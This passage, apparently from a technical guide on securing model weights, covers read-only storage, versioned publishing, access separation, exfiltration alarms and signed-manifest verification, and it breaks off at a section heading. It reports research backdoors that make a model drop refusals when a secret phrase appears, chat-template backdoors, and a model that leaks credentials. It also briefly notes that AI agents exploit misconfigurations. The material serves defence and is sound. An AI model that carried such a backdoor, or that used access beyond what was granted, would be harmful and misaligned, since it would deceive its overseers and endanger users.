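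**Shared read-only disk.** Of the four designs, this one enforces read-only access most strongly in an ordinary setup, because the disk service does not allow writing from several machines at all. Speed depends on what the operator buys. For a machine with eight H200 GPUs, Google Cloud lists a maximum of 10,000 MiB/s, at which the example model loads in 95 seconds. However, Google Cloud's worked example uses 4,000 MiB/s for the same machine type, at which loading would take about four minutes. Fifty nodes reading at the higher rate need 500,000 MiB/s in total, well within the limit for a disk of this size.

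The default throughput is much lower, at 24 MiB/s per GiB of disk. A 1,100 GiB disk would get 26,400 MiB/s, and 50 nodes starting together would need about 30 minutes. Google Cloud's sample configuration, written for a model with 7 billion weights, sets 2,400 MiB/s. An operator who copied it for the example model would wait five and a half hours. Google charges for the chosen throughput until the operator deletes the disk, even when no machine is using it, so an operator who wants fast mass restarts pays for that speed continuously. Google's best-case claim is that these disks load weights 11.9 times faster than downloading directly from a model registry.

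Each disk belongs to one zone. Google's Kubernetes service can present several disks in different zones as a single volume, but when the operator supplies existing disks, the service doesn't check that their contents match. Servers in two zones could therefore run different models under one name without triggering an error.

**Object storage.** A node can mount a bucket as a directory, for example with Google's Cloud Storage FUSE, or a loader can stream the files straight into memory. According to Google Cloud, a shared disk loads faster, but a bucket is easier to update. Easy updating is also an integrity risk, because anyone who has obtained write permission can replace a file just as easily. Retention locks and a new name for every version remove most of that risk.

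**Container image.** The node's kubelet downloads an image volume using the same kinds of credentials as for any other image, so the serving program doesn't need its own download token, as it would in a pod that downloads its own weights. The drawbacks are that each node's disk must hold a full copy, 50 TB in total for the example model, and that the image is far larger than registries and nodes usually handle.

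An image tag such as `v7` is a label that a publisher can move to different contents. When Kubernetes recreates a pod under the usual download policy, a node that already has an image with that tag reuses it, while a new node downloads whatever the tag now points to. The operator can prevent nodes from running different images under the same tag by naming the image by its digest, a hash computed from the contents.

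The shared disk is the best default for a fleet in one zone of a cloud that offers such disks. Elsewhere, object storage with retention locks is nearly as good, provided that serving nodes have no write permission.

### Publishing a new version

Read-only serving works only if publishers never need to edit files that nodes are using. The usual solution is to make every published version immutable and store the pointer to the current version, the only item that changes, somewhere else.

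1. The publisher copies the files to a new location, such as `example-model-v8`, which no serving node reads yet. In the procedure from Google Cloud, a single job writes them through a ReadWriteOnce claim. That mode still allows several pods on the same node to write. ReadWriteOncePod is stricter and allows only one pod in the whole cluster, if the storage driver supports it.
2. The publisher checks that every file has arrived and that its hash matches the training output.
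3. The publisher seals the version. For a shared disk, Google Cloud gives the order: unmount the disk, detach it from the machine that filled it, then switch it to READ_ONLY_MANY. Unmounting first ensures that the operating system has written out everything it was still holding in memory. In an object store, sealing means setting a retention date, and on an NFS server it can mean taking a read-only snapshot.
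4. One server loads the sealed version and answers test prompts. A version that fails is never repaired in place. The publisher makes a `v9`.
5. The publisher moves the pointer. In the configuration above, this means changing `claimName` from `example-model-v7` to `example-model-v8`, and Kubernetes then replaces the servers a few at a time.
6. The old version stays sealed until the last server using it has stopped and nobody expects to need it again. To go back to it, the publisher moves the pointer back.

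The procedure uses more storage during a release, when the example model takes up 2 TB. But a node can never load a half-written version, and the operator always knows which version a server has.

The pointer also needs protection, because someone who can change it can direct the nodes to an old or substituted version, which has the same effect as altering the weights. Permission to move the pointer should therefore be at least as hard to get as permission to publish. Each server should also look up the pointer only once, when it starts, and then use the full version name for every file. If a server instead looks up a name such as `latest` separately for each of 100 files, and the pointer changes during loading, it may get a mix of files from both versions.

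### What happens when a file changes during loading

Suppose a publisher instead copies version 8 over version 7 in place. The example model has 100 files of 10 GB each. A serving node reads them in order at 1 GB/s, so loading takes 1,000 seconds. The publisher overwrites them in the same order at 2 GB/s and finishes in 500 seconds. When overwriting begins, 20 nodes have finished loading, 10 nodes have each read 250 GB, and 20 have not started.

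The first 20 nodes have version 7. The last 20 get version 8, because the publisher stays ahead of them. The 10 nodes in the middle are 250 GB ahead of the publisher, which gains on them at 1 GB/s and catches up after 250 seconds, at the 500 GB mark. These 10 nodes read version 7 up to that point and version 8 after it, so they end up with half of each, a model that nobody trained or tested.

Whether anyone notices depends on how different the versions are. If version 8 has a different architecture, the tensor shapes won't match and loading will probably fail. If it is a further-trained version of the same model, every file is valid, all the shapes match, and the server starts normally. Its answers might be obviously broken or only slightly worse. Customers would see different behaviour depending on which server answered, and restarting a faulty server would make the problem disappear before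 an engineer could examine it.

On a network file system, the change from old to new weights can fall in the middle of a file. If the copying program empties the old file first, a server that has mapped the file into memory may crash. Object stores usually replace a whole file at once, so a file downloaded in a single request is consistent. The set of 100 files can still mix old and new versions, and so can one file if the loader fetches it in several requests. A shared disk in read-only mode can't have this problem because the publisher can't overwrite it.

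### Common faults

| Fault | How it shows | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A second mount is writable | Writes from the serving container fail, yet files change. Another container or pod uses the same storage without `readOnly` | Check everything that uses the storage, not just the server |
| The container is privileged | Nothing looks wrong in normal operation. The pod's description contains `privileged: true` or CAP_SYS_ADMIN | Remove the privilege, and refuse writes on the storage side |
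| The serving program writes its cache beside the weights | The server stops with a "Read-only file system" error, or compiles the model again at every start | Move the cache to a separate directory |
| The download token can write | Nothing shows on the mount. The store lists the token with write permission | Issue a token that can only read |

The cache fault tends to cause one of the others. An engineer whose server won't start gets it working by removing `readOnly: true`, and may never restore the setting. Giving the program a scratch directory from the beginning removes the reason to change the setting.

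An `emptyDir` survives a container crash but not the removal of the pod, so each new pod has to compile the model again. A writable cache shared by all 50 servers would save that time but introduce a worse risk than the one it replaced. The cache contains code that the servers run, so an intruder on one node could use it to reach the other 49, which makes a separate cache for each node safer.

Like a privileged container, a pod with write access to a directory on the node, which Kubernetes calls a `hostPath` volume, may be able to get around the read-only mount by undermining restrictions on other paths. According to the Kubernetes documentation, even a read-only `hostPath` volume can expose the node's system credentials and should be avoided where an alternative exists. Operators who keep local copies of weights in a plain directory on each node should therefore define it as a `local` PersistentVolume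 rather than a `hostPath` volume.

People often create tokens with too many permissions by following instructions literally. The Google Cloud guide calls for a Hugging Face token with a role of "at least Read". A token that can also write meets that requirement and works, so nobody has a reason to check it again. An intruder who steals it from a serving container can change every model that its owner can change.

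### A write test from a serving node

The operator can check most of this in a few minutes. The test should use a new file name so that it can't damage a weight file if a write unexpectedly succeeds. The first and third commands should run in a pod made from the same template as the real servers, with the same user and credentials. The second command needs administrator access to the node.

```sh
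# 1. In the serving container: create a file beside the weights.
touch /models/write-test-001
# Expected: "Read-only file system"

# 2. On the node, as administrator: is the attached disk read-only?
blockdev --getro /dev/WEIGHTS_DISK
# Expected: 1

# 3. With the serving pod's credentials: upload a small file to the store.
gcloud storage cp probe.txt gs://WEIGHT_BUCKET/write-test/
# Expected: error 403, permission denied
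```

For an NFS share, the second command has no disk to inspect. The administrator can instead mount the export for writing at a temporary path and try to create a file there. The server should refuse the attempt.

A "Permission denied" error from the first command should not count as a pass. It usually means that file ownership, not the mount, blocked the write, so a program running as a more privileged user might succeed. A result of 0 from the second command means that the node could write to the disk if someone changed the mount. The test should run again after every change to the pod template, the storage or the credentials.

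If a file appears, the operator should take the node out of service, remove its write access and compare every published weight file with the publisher's hashes, because someone else may already have used that access to change the weights.

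## Deciding who may publish, read and copy weights

Read permission for plaintext weights needs at least as much care as write permission, because anyone who can read the weights can copy them. Companies tend to guard write permission closely and give out read permission freely, because reading does most files no harm. A weight store can therefore pass every write test while dozens of people still have permission to download the model. Under RAND's SL3 benchmark, even authorized staff have no direct read access to any copy of the weights, because such access "enables trivial copying".

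RAND also points out that controls on insiders work against outsiders who have taken over an employee's account or computer. If a developer gives 300 people read access, an attacker could get to the weights by taking over any one of their accounts or computers, even if all 300 people are honest.

### An access table for the example model

The table is for a setup in which the training job encrypts the weight files before they reach the store, and a separate key service controls who may decrypt them. Copying the model then requires two permissions, one to fetch the encrypted files (the ciphertext) and one to decrypt them. The publisher is an automated job started by a release engineer, and the approver is someone other than that engineer.

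| Identity | Read ciphertext | Decrypt | Write a new version | Delete | Change the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training job | No | No | To a staging area only | No | No |
| Publisher | Yes | No | Yes, after approval | No | No |
| Approver | No | No | Approves only | Approves only | Approves only |
| Serving node | During a cold start | During a cold start | No | No | No |
| Researcher | No | No | No | No | No |
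| Storage administrator | Yes | No | No | Files, after approval | For the store, after approval |
| Key administrator | No | No | No | Keys, after approval | For the keys, after approval |

The training job produces the weights and has them unencrypted in memory, so no permission on the store can hide them from it. The permissions in the table stop an intruder in the training cluster from replacing a published model, but not from copying the weights in memory. To resume after a crash, the job reads its own checkpoints from a separate area with a separate key.

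The publisher has to copy files and check their hashes. It can do both without decrypting the files if the training job recorded the hashes of the encrypted versions. The approver needs the version name, the hashes and the test results, but not the files themselves.

The serving node is the only identity in the table that can both fetch and decrypt published weights. It needs both permissions to load them, so the grant should end when loading finishes.

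A storage administrator moves, repairs and backs up files without needing to read them. A key administrator creates keys and sets the rules for their use, but can't use them. Destroying a key makes every copy encrypted with it useless, including the backups, so it needs the same approval as deleting the weights, and preferably a waiting period.

Separation of duties means dividing rights so that no single identity can do serious damage. For a weight store, these pairs should stay apart:

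- **Read ciphertext and decrypt.** Together they allow copying, so no person should have both.
- **Write and approve.** Together they let one person publish altered weights.
- **Write and delete.** Someone with both can delete version 7 and put other files under its name.
- **Change the store's policy and change the key policy.** Someone with both can grant themselves every other right in the table.
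- **Read weights and edit the access log.** Someone with both can copy the model and remove the evidence.

People may have broader rights than the table shows. In Kubernetes, each pod runs under a service account, which is its identity within the cluster. By default, anyone who can create pods in a namespace can run one under any service account there. A researcher who can deploy to the servers' namespace therefore has all the serving node's rights, even though the researcher's row in the table is blank. The servers need their own namespace, in which only the deployment system can create pods.

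### What a stolen serving credential is worth

A static key is a string that works like a password until someone revokes it. Engineers paste such keys into configuration files, and copies end up in code repositories, backups and chat messages. Workload identity replaces the stored secret with evidence of which program is asking:

1. Kubernetes gives the pod a signed token that names its service account and expires soon.
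2. The server sends the token to the cloud's identity service, which checks the signature and looks up the account's rights.
3. The identity service returns a storage credential, which typically lasts about an hour.
4. The server repeats the exchange if it needs more time.

Nobody has to handle a long-lived secret, and an old credential that turns up in a log is worthless. An hour is still a long time for a fast download, however. Suppose an intruder steals a credential that can both fetch and decrypt the example model:

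| Stolen credential | Store accepts it from anywhere | Store accepts it only from the serving network |
|---|---|---|
| Static key | The whole model, and every later version until someone revokes the key | Useless from outside. From a machine inside, the same as on the left |
| One-hour credential | 450 GB over a one-gigabit line, or the whole model in 17 minutes at 1 GB/s | Useless from outside. An intruder who controls a node can keep requesting new ones |

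For a file of this size, restricting the network protects better against a newly stolen credential than shortening the credential's life. An operator should do both, because the restriction doesn't stop an intruder who is already inside, and a short life at least limits how long the credential works after the intruder loses access to the node.

The deployment system can restrict access further by granting it only when it has ordered a node to start. A node that restarts once a week and takes 17 minutes to load the weights needs access to the store for less than 0.2% of the week. This makes the deployment system a target, since anyone who controls it can order a start.

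Workload identity also depends on a trustworthy host, because anyone with administrator access to a node can usually obtain the tokens of the pods running on it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), proposes that accelerators prove their identity with keys built into the hardware.

### Two-person authorization and the size of the group

Under two-person authorization, one person requests an action and another must approve it before the system carries it out. For the example model, this requirement should cover publishing a version, moving the pointer, deleting files or keys, changing either policy and making a full copy. RAND's SL3 benchmark requires several people to approve each full copy, including a senior executive such as the head of information security. It also requires two people to approve changes to sensitive code, and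 warns against any feature that lets someone force a change through.

Thiergart and colleagues would require at least one specially vetted custodian to take part in every operation on the weights. They suggest enforcing this with either an approval workflow or a cryptographic secret split between two people so that neither can act alone. The workflow is easier to run, but its server must be able to act once both people approve, so anyone who can log in to it as an administrator may be able to skip the approvals. Their draft also repeats advice from NIST, the US standards institute, to consider rotating the duty so that two people have less opportunity to collude.

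RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless that number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND's benchmark allows 20 people to make copies, 50 to work directly with weights on an isolated network and 100 to run code under an output limit. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) has since proposed 262 controls for SL3, which RAND considers feasible within six to 12 months.

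A rough calculation favours giving fewer people access. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance each year of bribing or hacking any given employee, independently of the others. If one person can copy the weights alone, the attacker's chance of compromising at least one is 18% with 20 people and 63% with 100. If copying takes two people, the chance of compromising at least two is 1.7% with 20 people and 26% with 100. A group of 100 with a two-person rule is therefore more vulnerable than a group of 20 without one. The 1% is invented and real attempts aren't independent, but the size of the group clearly still matters when a second person must approve copying.

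### Inventories, logs and alarms

An inventory of copies should record where each copy is, which version it holds, who approved it and when it must be destroyed. RAND's list of controls includes a central inventory of production models, but this is too narrow for weights because staging areas, test servers and backups can hold the same files. Under RAND's SL2 benchmark, developers must either prevent unapproved copies technically or search for them regularly. Searching by hash finds careless copies but misses compressed or re-encrypted ones, because their hashes are different.

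The access log should record the identity, the version, the number of bytes and the machine that requested them. RAND recommends keeping it in a system that accepts new entries but doesn't allow edits. Operators need to check that the log exists, because cloud object stores often don't record individual reads unless the customer turns that on. With a shared disk, the cloud provider can log which machines attach it but not which files they read. An administrator can also copy the whole disk as a snapshot without opening a file, so creating or sharing a snapshot should trigger its own alarm.

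Suppose node 17 has been serving customers for six days. At 03:10 its identity starts reading the 100 weight files, and 17 minutes later it has fetched all of them, though nobody ordered a restart. A running server doesn't need to read the weights again, so this should trigger an alarm.

At 09:00 the same morning, demand rises and the deployment system starts 20 idle nodes. Their legitimate reads total 20 TB within the hour, 20 times as much as node 17 read. An alarm on total volume that is sensitive enough to catch the night-time read would go off every morning, and staff would learn to ignore it. A better rule lets a node read one version once each time the deployment system starts it. The rule should also add up reads over weeks, since an intruder could take 10 GB a day and have the whole model after 100 days.

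The response has to be fast. If log entries take ten minutes to arrive, an intruder reading at 1 GB/s will have copied 600 GB by then. The system should therefore automatically withdraw access from any identity that reads without a matching start. If it withdraws access by mistake, one node is affected and the other 49 keep running.

An operator can also publish a decoy model that no server ever loads, so almost any read of it deserves investigation. Decoys and read logs don't catch an intruder who copies the weights from a server's memory or during a genuine cold start, because the log then contains only the expected read. Catching that kind of theft depends on limiting and monitoring data where it leaves the network.

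### Running experiments without holding the files

Researchers have the best case for an exception, because some of their work depends on seeing what happens inside the model. RAND describes three kinds of access that would allow this work without letting researchers copy the weights.

A reviewed interface offers a fixed set of operations. To fine-tune a model, for example, a researcher could send vectors in, receive the final layer's output, and send back gradients (the numbers used to adjust the model). Using the interface is quick once it exists, but a new kind of experiment may need a new operation and another security review. The review is difficult because harmless-looking functions can leak the weights. RAND's simplest example is a function that returns a single weight, which someone could call repeatedly until they had them all. RAND also notes that much popular software for debugging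 and interpretability (the study of how a model works internally) needs full access to the weights, so teams would have to adapt or replace it.

An output-limited server runs any code the researcher uploads but returns very little data. RAND suggests limiting total output to less than 1% of the weights' size per year, and also mentions a quota of 1 GB per month for each of perhaps 50 accounts. These limits conflict for the example model, where 1% is 10 GB a year but 50 full quotas allow 600 GB a year. One dishonest researcher would need 83 years to copy the model at 1 GB a month, while someone controlling all 50 accounts would need 20 months. RAND also advises assuming that a useful copy might be only a tenth of the full size, which cuts the 20 months to two. Individual quotas slow down a lone insider, but the server also needs a cap on total output.

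Divided among 50 people, a cap of 10 GB a year would allow each person about 17 MB a month. If the model's layers are 16,384 numbers wide and each number takes two bytes, a researcher could export the internal state at one layer for only about 500 tokens a month. Researchers would have to do nearly all their analysis on the server and take out only summaries and charts.

The most flexible arrangement is an isolated network in a guarded room. Researchers can run anything there and see all the output, but can't bring devices in or take storage out. RAND considers it promising for the most demanding work, though expensive and hard to scale.

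A stricter draft by Thiergart and colleagues prohibits interactive coding inside a Weight Enclave, the isolated network that holds the protected weights. Researchers could do interpretability work there only with code that has passed testing and been cryptographically signed, so they would have to prototype elsewhere. If testing and signing took one working day, a researcher who now tries 20 variations in an afternoon would need a month to run them one after another. Submitting all 20 together would help only if the researcher could plan them in advance, which exploratory work often doesn't allow. The delay may be acceptable for the few models that a state would spend heavily to steal, but an output-limited server seems a better compromise for the rest.

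Similar choices arise with outside evaluators. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British security think tank RUSI, recommends shared definitions of black-box, grey-box and white-box access, which broadly mean seeing only a model's answers, some of its internals or all of them. It also warns against letting security concerns impede safety-critical evaluations. An evaluator can have white-box access without being sent the files, by using the same restricted server or room as the staff.

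AI agents run a growing share of experiments, often with the credentials of the researcher who started the agent. In October 2026, NIST and two US security agencies, the NSA and CISA, published voluntary practices for organizations that train and test AI agents. The agencies recommend giving agents only the access a task requires and paying particular attention to any channel for copying weights, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* adds that developers should expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations often. An agent should therefore have its own identity, with fewer permissions than the researcher has.

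### Where access schemes fail

Emergency access is the usual exception to all these rules. If the identity service fails, none of the 50 nodes can complete a cold start, so operators keep a spare account that bypasses it. That account tends to have every right, a static password and no second approver, though it rarely needs all of that. Nodes must be able to read the weights to restore service, but nobody needs to download them, so the emergency role can be limited to starting servers and moving the pointer back to an earlier approved version. Each use should set off an alarm, and the credential should expire within hours.

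Thiergart and colleagues include NIST's caution that organizations should consider the risks of dual authorization when public or environmental safety requires an immediate response. An ordinary outage rarely meets that description. A sensible rule is to let one person withdraw access in an emergency but require two people to grant it. RAND's SL5 benchmark is much stricter and rules out any way of recovering lost keys, which could mean losing the weights permanently.

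Companies usually disable employees' logins on their last day, but that doesn't cancel a static key they copied, a shared password they remember or a scheduled job that still runs with their permissions. Keeping old permissions after changing teams causes a similar problem. A former storage administrator who joins the key team, for example, may end up with access to both the storage and the keys, a combination the rules forbid. Under RAND's SL3 benchmark, permissions expire unless someone renews them, so forgotten ones lapse automatically.

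If someone takes material before leaving, as Linwei Ding did at Google, none of this recovers it. RAND cites a US Defense Department finding that people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of exfiltration. Thiergart and colleagues propose suspending access when such signs appear and placing restrictions on custodians after they leave.

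Cloud administrators who control the developer's top-level account can often change both the store's policy and the key policy, overriding the limits the table sets for the two administrators. Keeping the key service under a separate account, with different people in charge, prevents this.

The provider's staff are harder to guard against because they control the machines. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka (2025) argued that weights are at most as secure as the companies whose computers hold them. Anthropic's policy at the time was to protect strongly against corporate espionage teams, but Habryka thought that a team at Amazon, Google or Microsoft, acting on a senior executive's orders, could extract the weights from machines in its own data centre. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that the company applied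 the same protections in cloud environments as elsewhere. Another Anthropic employee said that the policy did not cover this threat because it excluded "sophisticated" insiders, meaning people who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. He also doubted that executives would approve such a theft.

They disagreed about how many people that definition covers. Habryka estimated 2,000 to 3,000, while the Anthropic employee didn't believe that thousands of people at the cloud companies had authorized access to the weights. Habryka was counting everyone who could reach the machines, authorized or not, which is the right count for deciding whom to defend against. The employee is probably right that a cloud company's leaders would have too much to lose to approve a theft, but a bribed technician could act without their approval.

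## Checking that the loaded weights are the published ones

A bribed technician could also alter weights, and every serving node would still mount them read-only. The nodes would likewise mount files that someone altered before publication, or an older version with a known fault if someone moved the pointer to it. Each node therefore needs a way to check the files without trusting the store.

### From a hash to a signed manifest

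A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32 bytes. Changing a single bit of a 10 GB weight file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A node that has the correct hash can detect any change by hashing the file again and comparing the two.

The difficulty is knowing the right hash. If the publisher stores it beside the weights, someone who can replace the file can replace the hash too. A digital signature solves this:

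1. The training job computes a hash of each file as it writes the file out.
2. It lists the file names and hashes in a manifest. For the example model, with 100 weight files and a few small ones, the manifest takes up about 10 KB.
3. A signing program signs the manifest with a private key. Anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can make one.
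4. At a cold start, the serving node checks the signature, hashes every file and compares the results with the manifest. It rejects the model if a file is missing, changed or not on the list.

The node must get the public key from somewhere other than the weight store, such as its container image. Otherwise an intruder in the store could replace the weights, the manifest and the key together. An administrator of the node can still turn off the check, which is one reason to use attestation (hardware-signed evidence of what software a machine is running).

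The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has standardized the format. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate signature file that contains the list of hashes and one signature covering the whole list. The publisher can sign a model of any format or size without modifying or repackaging it. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, the hashes form a statement in a standard format called in-toto, an envelope joins the statement to its signature, and an outer bundle holds both.

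Publishers can sign with a company certificate, a plain key pair or Sigstore, an open-source signing service. With Sigstore's keyless option, the publisher logs in through an existing account and receives a certificate that expires within minutes, so there is no long-lived key to steal. Anyone with an account, including an attacker, can get a valid signature this way. The verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore takes the expected signer's identity and the provider that verifies it as inputs. Sigstore's public service records signatures in a public log, so a developer with unreleased models would probably prefer a private instance, which the OpenSSF format also supports.

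NVIDIA's NGC catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting the specification, according to HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write it. NVIDIA also signs the models in its NIM packages so that customers can check them before deployment. But many repositories offer little cryptographic assurance of where a model came from or who has modified it, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026).

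### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key or account signed the manifest, and matching hashes prove that the files are the ones it lists. Neither is evidence that the model behaves well. If someone poisoned the training data or altered the weights before they were first hashed, the developer will sign the bad model without knowing it. An intruder who controls the signing job can get valid signatures for any files.

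The proof also covers only the listed files. Pillar Security's *From discovery to large scale validation* describes tests of chat template backdoors on 18 open models. A chat template is a short piece of text that arranges a conversation before the model reads it, so a backdoor there leaves every weight unchanged. NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) recommends hashes or signatures for a model and its components, artifacts and documentation. The guidance does not cover deployment, so a developer has to decide separately when the serving nodes should check them.

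Suppose the developer replaced version 7 because it gave dangerous answers to certain prompts. Its files still match its manifest and the signature is still valid, so the nodes will accept it if someone moves the pointer back.

To prevent this, the approver can sign a second, small record each time the pointer moves. It gives the version to load, the hash of that version's manifest, an expiry date and a release number that always goes up. Nodes reject any record with a release number lower than the latest one issued. A newly started node does not have the earlier release numbers, so the deployment system must keep the latest one outside the weight store. The expiry date limits how long an intruder can hold back a new record and keep nodes on the old one.

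Numbering releases separately from models still lets the approver return to an old model version. If release 31 specified version 7 and release 32 specified version 8, the approver can go back by signing a release 33 that specifies version 7.

### When to check

| Time of check | What it catches | What it misses | Cost at a cold start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, when files arrive | Damage or replacement on the way | Any later change to the stored copy | None |
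| In full at every start | Any change made before the check | A change between the check and loading | Hashing 1 TB, and sometimes reading it twice |
| Block by block, as the node reads | Any change to the stored data | A change to data already in memory | Hashing spread over the load, and 0.8% more storage |

Checking the weights on arrival is enough to protect against accidents if the store then makes that version immutable. This check doesn't protect against tampering by a storage administrator or by an intruder who can write to a node's local cache. Cached copies may stay on a writable disk for weeks, so nodes should check them at every start.

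Linux has two tools for checking data block by block, dm-verity for a whole disk and fs-verity for single files. Both use a Merkle tree, a hierarchy of hashes. The publisher's machine divides the data into blocks, usually of 4,096 bytes, and hashes each one. It packs these hashes into new blocks, 128 to a block, hashes those, and repeats until a single root hash is left. The kernel can check any block by hashing it and the few blocks above it in the tree, without reading the other files. The trees for the example model take up about 7.9 GB.

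Building a file's hash tree with fs-verity makes the file read-only, and the kernel then checks every read against the tree, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *fs-verity* page. Fs-verity works on three Linux file systems (ext4, f2fs and btrfs), so nodes can't use it for weights they read from an NFS share or a mounted bucket. On a shared ext4 disk, the publisher has to build the trees before making the disk read-only.

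An intruder may still be able to delete a protected file and substitute another with its own matching hash tree. The node must therefore compare each file's root hash with a signed value before loading, which takes almost no time. With dm-verity, the node supplies the trusted root hash when it sets up the disk, and the hash also covers file names and directories. That makes dm-verity the better choice for a sealed disk that holds one version.

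### The gap between checking a file and using it

A simple startup script hashes all 100 files and then starts the server, which opens the files and reads them again. At 1 GB/s, reading them all takes 1,000 seconds, so the server loads the first file more than 16 minutes after the script checked it. Someone who can write to the node's cache could replace the file during that time, and the log would still show that the check succeeded.

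If nobody can write to the disk, a gap between checking the weights and loading them does little harm. Otherwise, the loader should read each piece once, hash it in memory and send those same bytes to the accelerator. Hashing a memory-mapped file is slightly less safe, because the operating system may drop part of the file from memory and later reread it from disk. The first files reach the accelerator before the last ones have been checked, so the server must not answer requests until every file has passed.

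Block-level checks avoid the problem because the kernel verifies data again whenever it refetches it. However, fs-verity doesn't support direct reads that bypass the page cache, and some fast loaders depend on them. In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) instead compute the hashes on the GPU, with a method that supports transfers straight from storage to the GPU. They report that the time-critical part of checking a model became up to 269 times faster, which doesn't mean that cold starts become 269 times shorter.

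### What checking costs

If one processor core can hash 2 GB/s, hashing the example model takes 500 seconds in one stream, or about 31 seconds when split evenly across 16 parallel streams. But SHA-256 has to process a file in order, so a single file can't be split between streams. With 100 files, the 16 streams need seven rounds of five seconds, or 35 seconds in total.

The 16 streams need 32 GB/s of data, however, and even the fastest node in the earlier table reads only 10 GB/s. For that node, the result depends mostly on how many times it reads the files:

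| Method | Time until the weights are checked and loaded |
|---|---|
| Load without checking | 100 seconds |
| Hash during loading, 16 streams | about 100 seconds |
| Hash during loading, one stream | 500 seconds |
| Hash with 16 streams, then read everything again to load it | 200 seconds |

Five streams are enough to keep up with the storage. If all 50 nodes start together and share 10 GB/s, each receives 0.2 GB/s, and a single stream can hash data ten times as fast as it arrives. Hashing the weights as they load then adds almost nothing to the 83-minute wait, but reading them a second time to hash them doubles it. A developer who finds full checks too slow should first check whether the weights are being read twice.

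### File formats that can run code

Some model weights are stored as Pickle files, which contain instructions for rebuilding Python objects. These instructions can call any function on the machine, so loading a malicious file can run an attacker's program with all the server's permissions, including permission to read and decrypt weights. Researchers at F5 Labs, quoted in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, say attackers have hidden programs in model files this way and warn against treating a repository's own scans as a guarantee of safety.

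Safetensors files can't run code when loaded, but using them doesn't make the rest of the download safe. Some open models come with their own Python code, which the loading software runs if the operator allows it. The operator should leave that option off, or review the code and include it in the manifest. The node should also finish checking any file that can run code before opening it, so hashing during loading is suitable only for formats like Safetensors.

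### Evidence on altered weights

In October 2026, *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) announced joint guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA for companies that run open-weight models. Help Net Security reports that the guidance tells companies to "establish provenance before behavior", which means using signatures to confirm that a file is the published one before testing how the model acts. If a model has no signature, the company should record its integrity as an open risk. Checking provenance first is the right order because a test result applies only to the exact files tested.

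An attacker can change a model's behavior by altering a very small fraction of its weights. Some new models keep part of what they have learned in a large lookup table, and a few tensors control how values from the table enter the computation. *BadEngram* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that altered six of those tensors in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model with 176 billion weights. The attack changed 32.8 million weights, or 0.019% of the total, so that the model would stop refusing harmful requests when a secret phrase appeared in the prompt.

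| Model | HarmBench, 115 harmful requests | AdvBench, 50 harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Original, without the phrase | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Original, with the phrase | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Altered, without the phrase | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Altered, with the phrase | 47.8% | 64.0% |

The percentages are the rates at which the model gave harmful answers. The researchers trained a separate altered copy for each set of requests and wrapped every request in text designed to get around refusals, so the rates may differ for plainer prompts. Without the phrase, the altered copies looked as safe as the original or slightly safer. One answered 84 of 100 ordinary factual questions correctly, compared with 87 for the original, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Behavioural tests would almost certainly miss this backdoor unless the testers guessed the phrase.

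A hash check detects the altered copy immediately. Fogel and colleagues tested a program that compares the files with a signed manifest before loading, and it accepted the original and rejected the altered copy. The program would not catch a model that was already malicious when the publisher signed it. Checking only the lookup table would have missed the attack, which left the table untouched. A quick sample would probably fail too, because a check of 1,000 random blocks would miss a change to 0.019% of the example model's blocks about 83% of the time.

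Such attacks can also be cheap. Help Net Security reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in a smaller Qwen model using a public dataset and a rented GPU. When the researchers ran the model through a coding tool, the trigger caused it to leak a project's credentials. Both cases are demonstrations by security researchers, not attacks found in use.

Models without signatures can be checked by weaker methods. Microsoft published research in February 2026 towards a scanner for backdoored models. Cisco's Model Provenance Kit compares two models' structure and weights to determine whether they share an origin, according to Help Net Security. Some of the signals it uses survive fine-tuning, so a copy with 0.019% of its weights altered would presumably still register as closely related to the original. The tool can expose a false claim about a model's origin, but it can't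 replace a hash check.

### When a check fails

If a file's hash doesn't match the expected one, the server should refuse to start and never fall back on an unchecked copy. It should log the file name and both hashes, keep the bad file for investigators, and try once more from another copy. Kubernetes normally keeps restarting a failed container, and each attempt could read another 1 TB from the store, so the deployment system should stop after the second failure and withdraw the node's access.

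If one node fails the check while the others start normally, the likely causes are a faulty disk, a damaged cache or an intruder on that node. If every new node fails, someone has probably changed the store or made a mistake in publishing. The operator should then halt all planned restarts, because the running servers hold weights that passed the check and can keep answering requests. With block-level checks, a failure appears as a read error or a crash during loading, which engineers may mistake for a broken disk unless the alert names the failed check.

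An attacker can use a strict check to keep new servers from starting by changing one bit of a stored file. During an outage, engineers will be tempted to turn the check off, which may be what the attacker wants. Turning it off should require two people. A second verified copy, under different administrators, would let the servers start with the check still on, but the developer would have one more copy to guard against theft.

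## Encrypting stored weights and releasing the key to a starting node

Encryption makes an extra copy of the weights less dangerous to keep. Someone who steals only the encrypted files can't run the model without the key, so secrecy depends mostly on protecting a key of a few bytes rather than a terabyte of weights. It is hard to get the key to a new serving node at any hour without also giving it to an intruder.

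### What disk and bucket encryption stops
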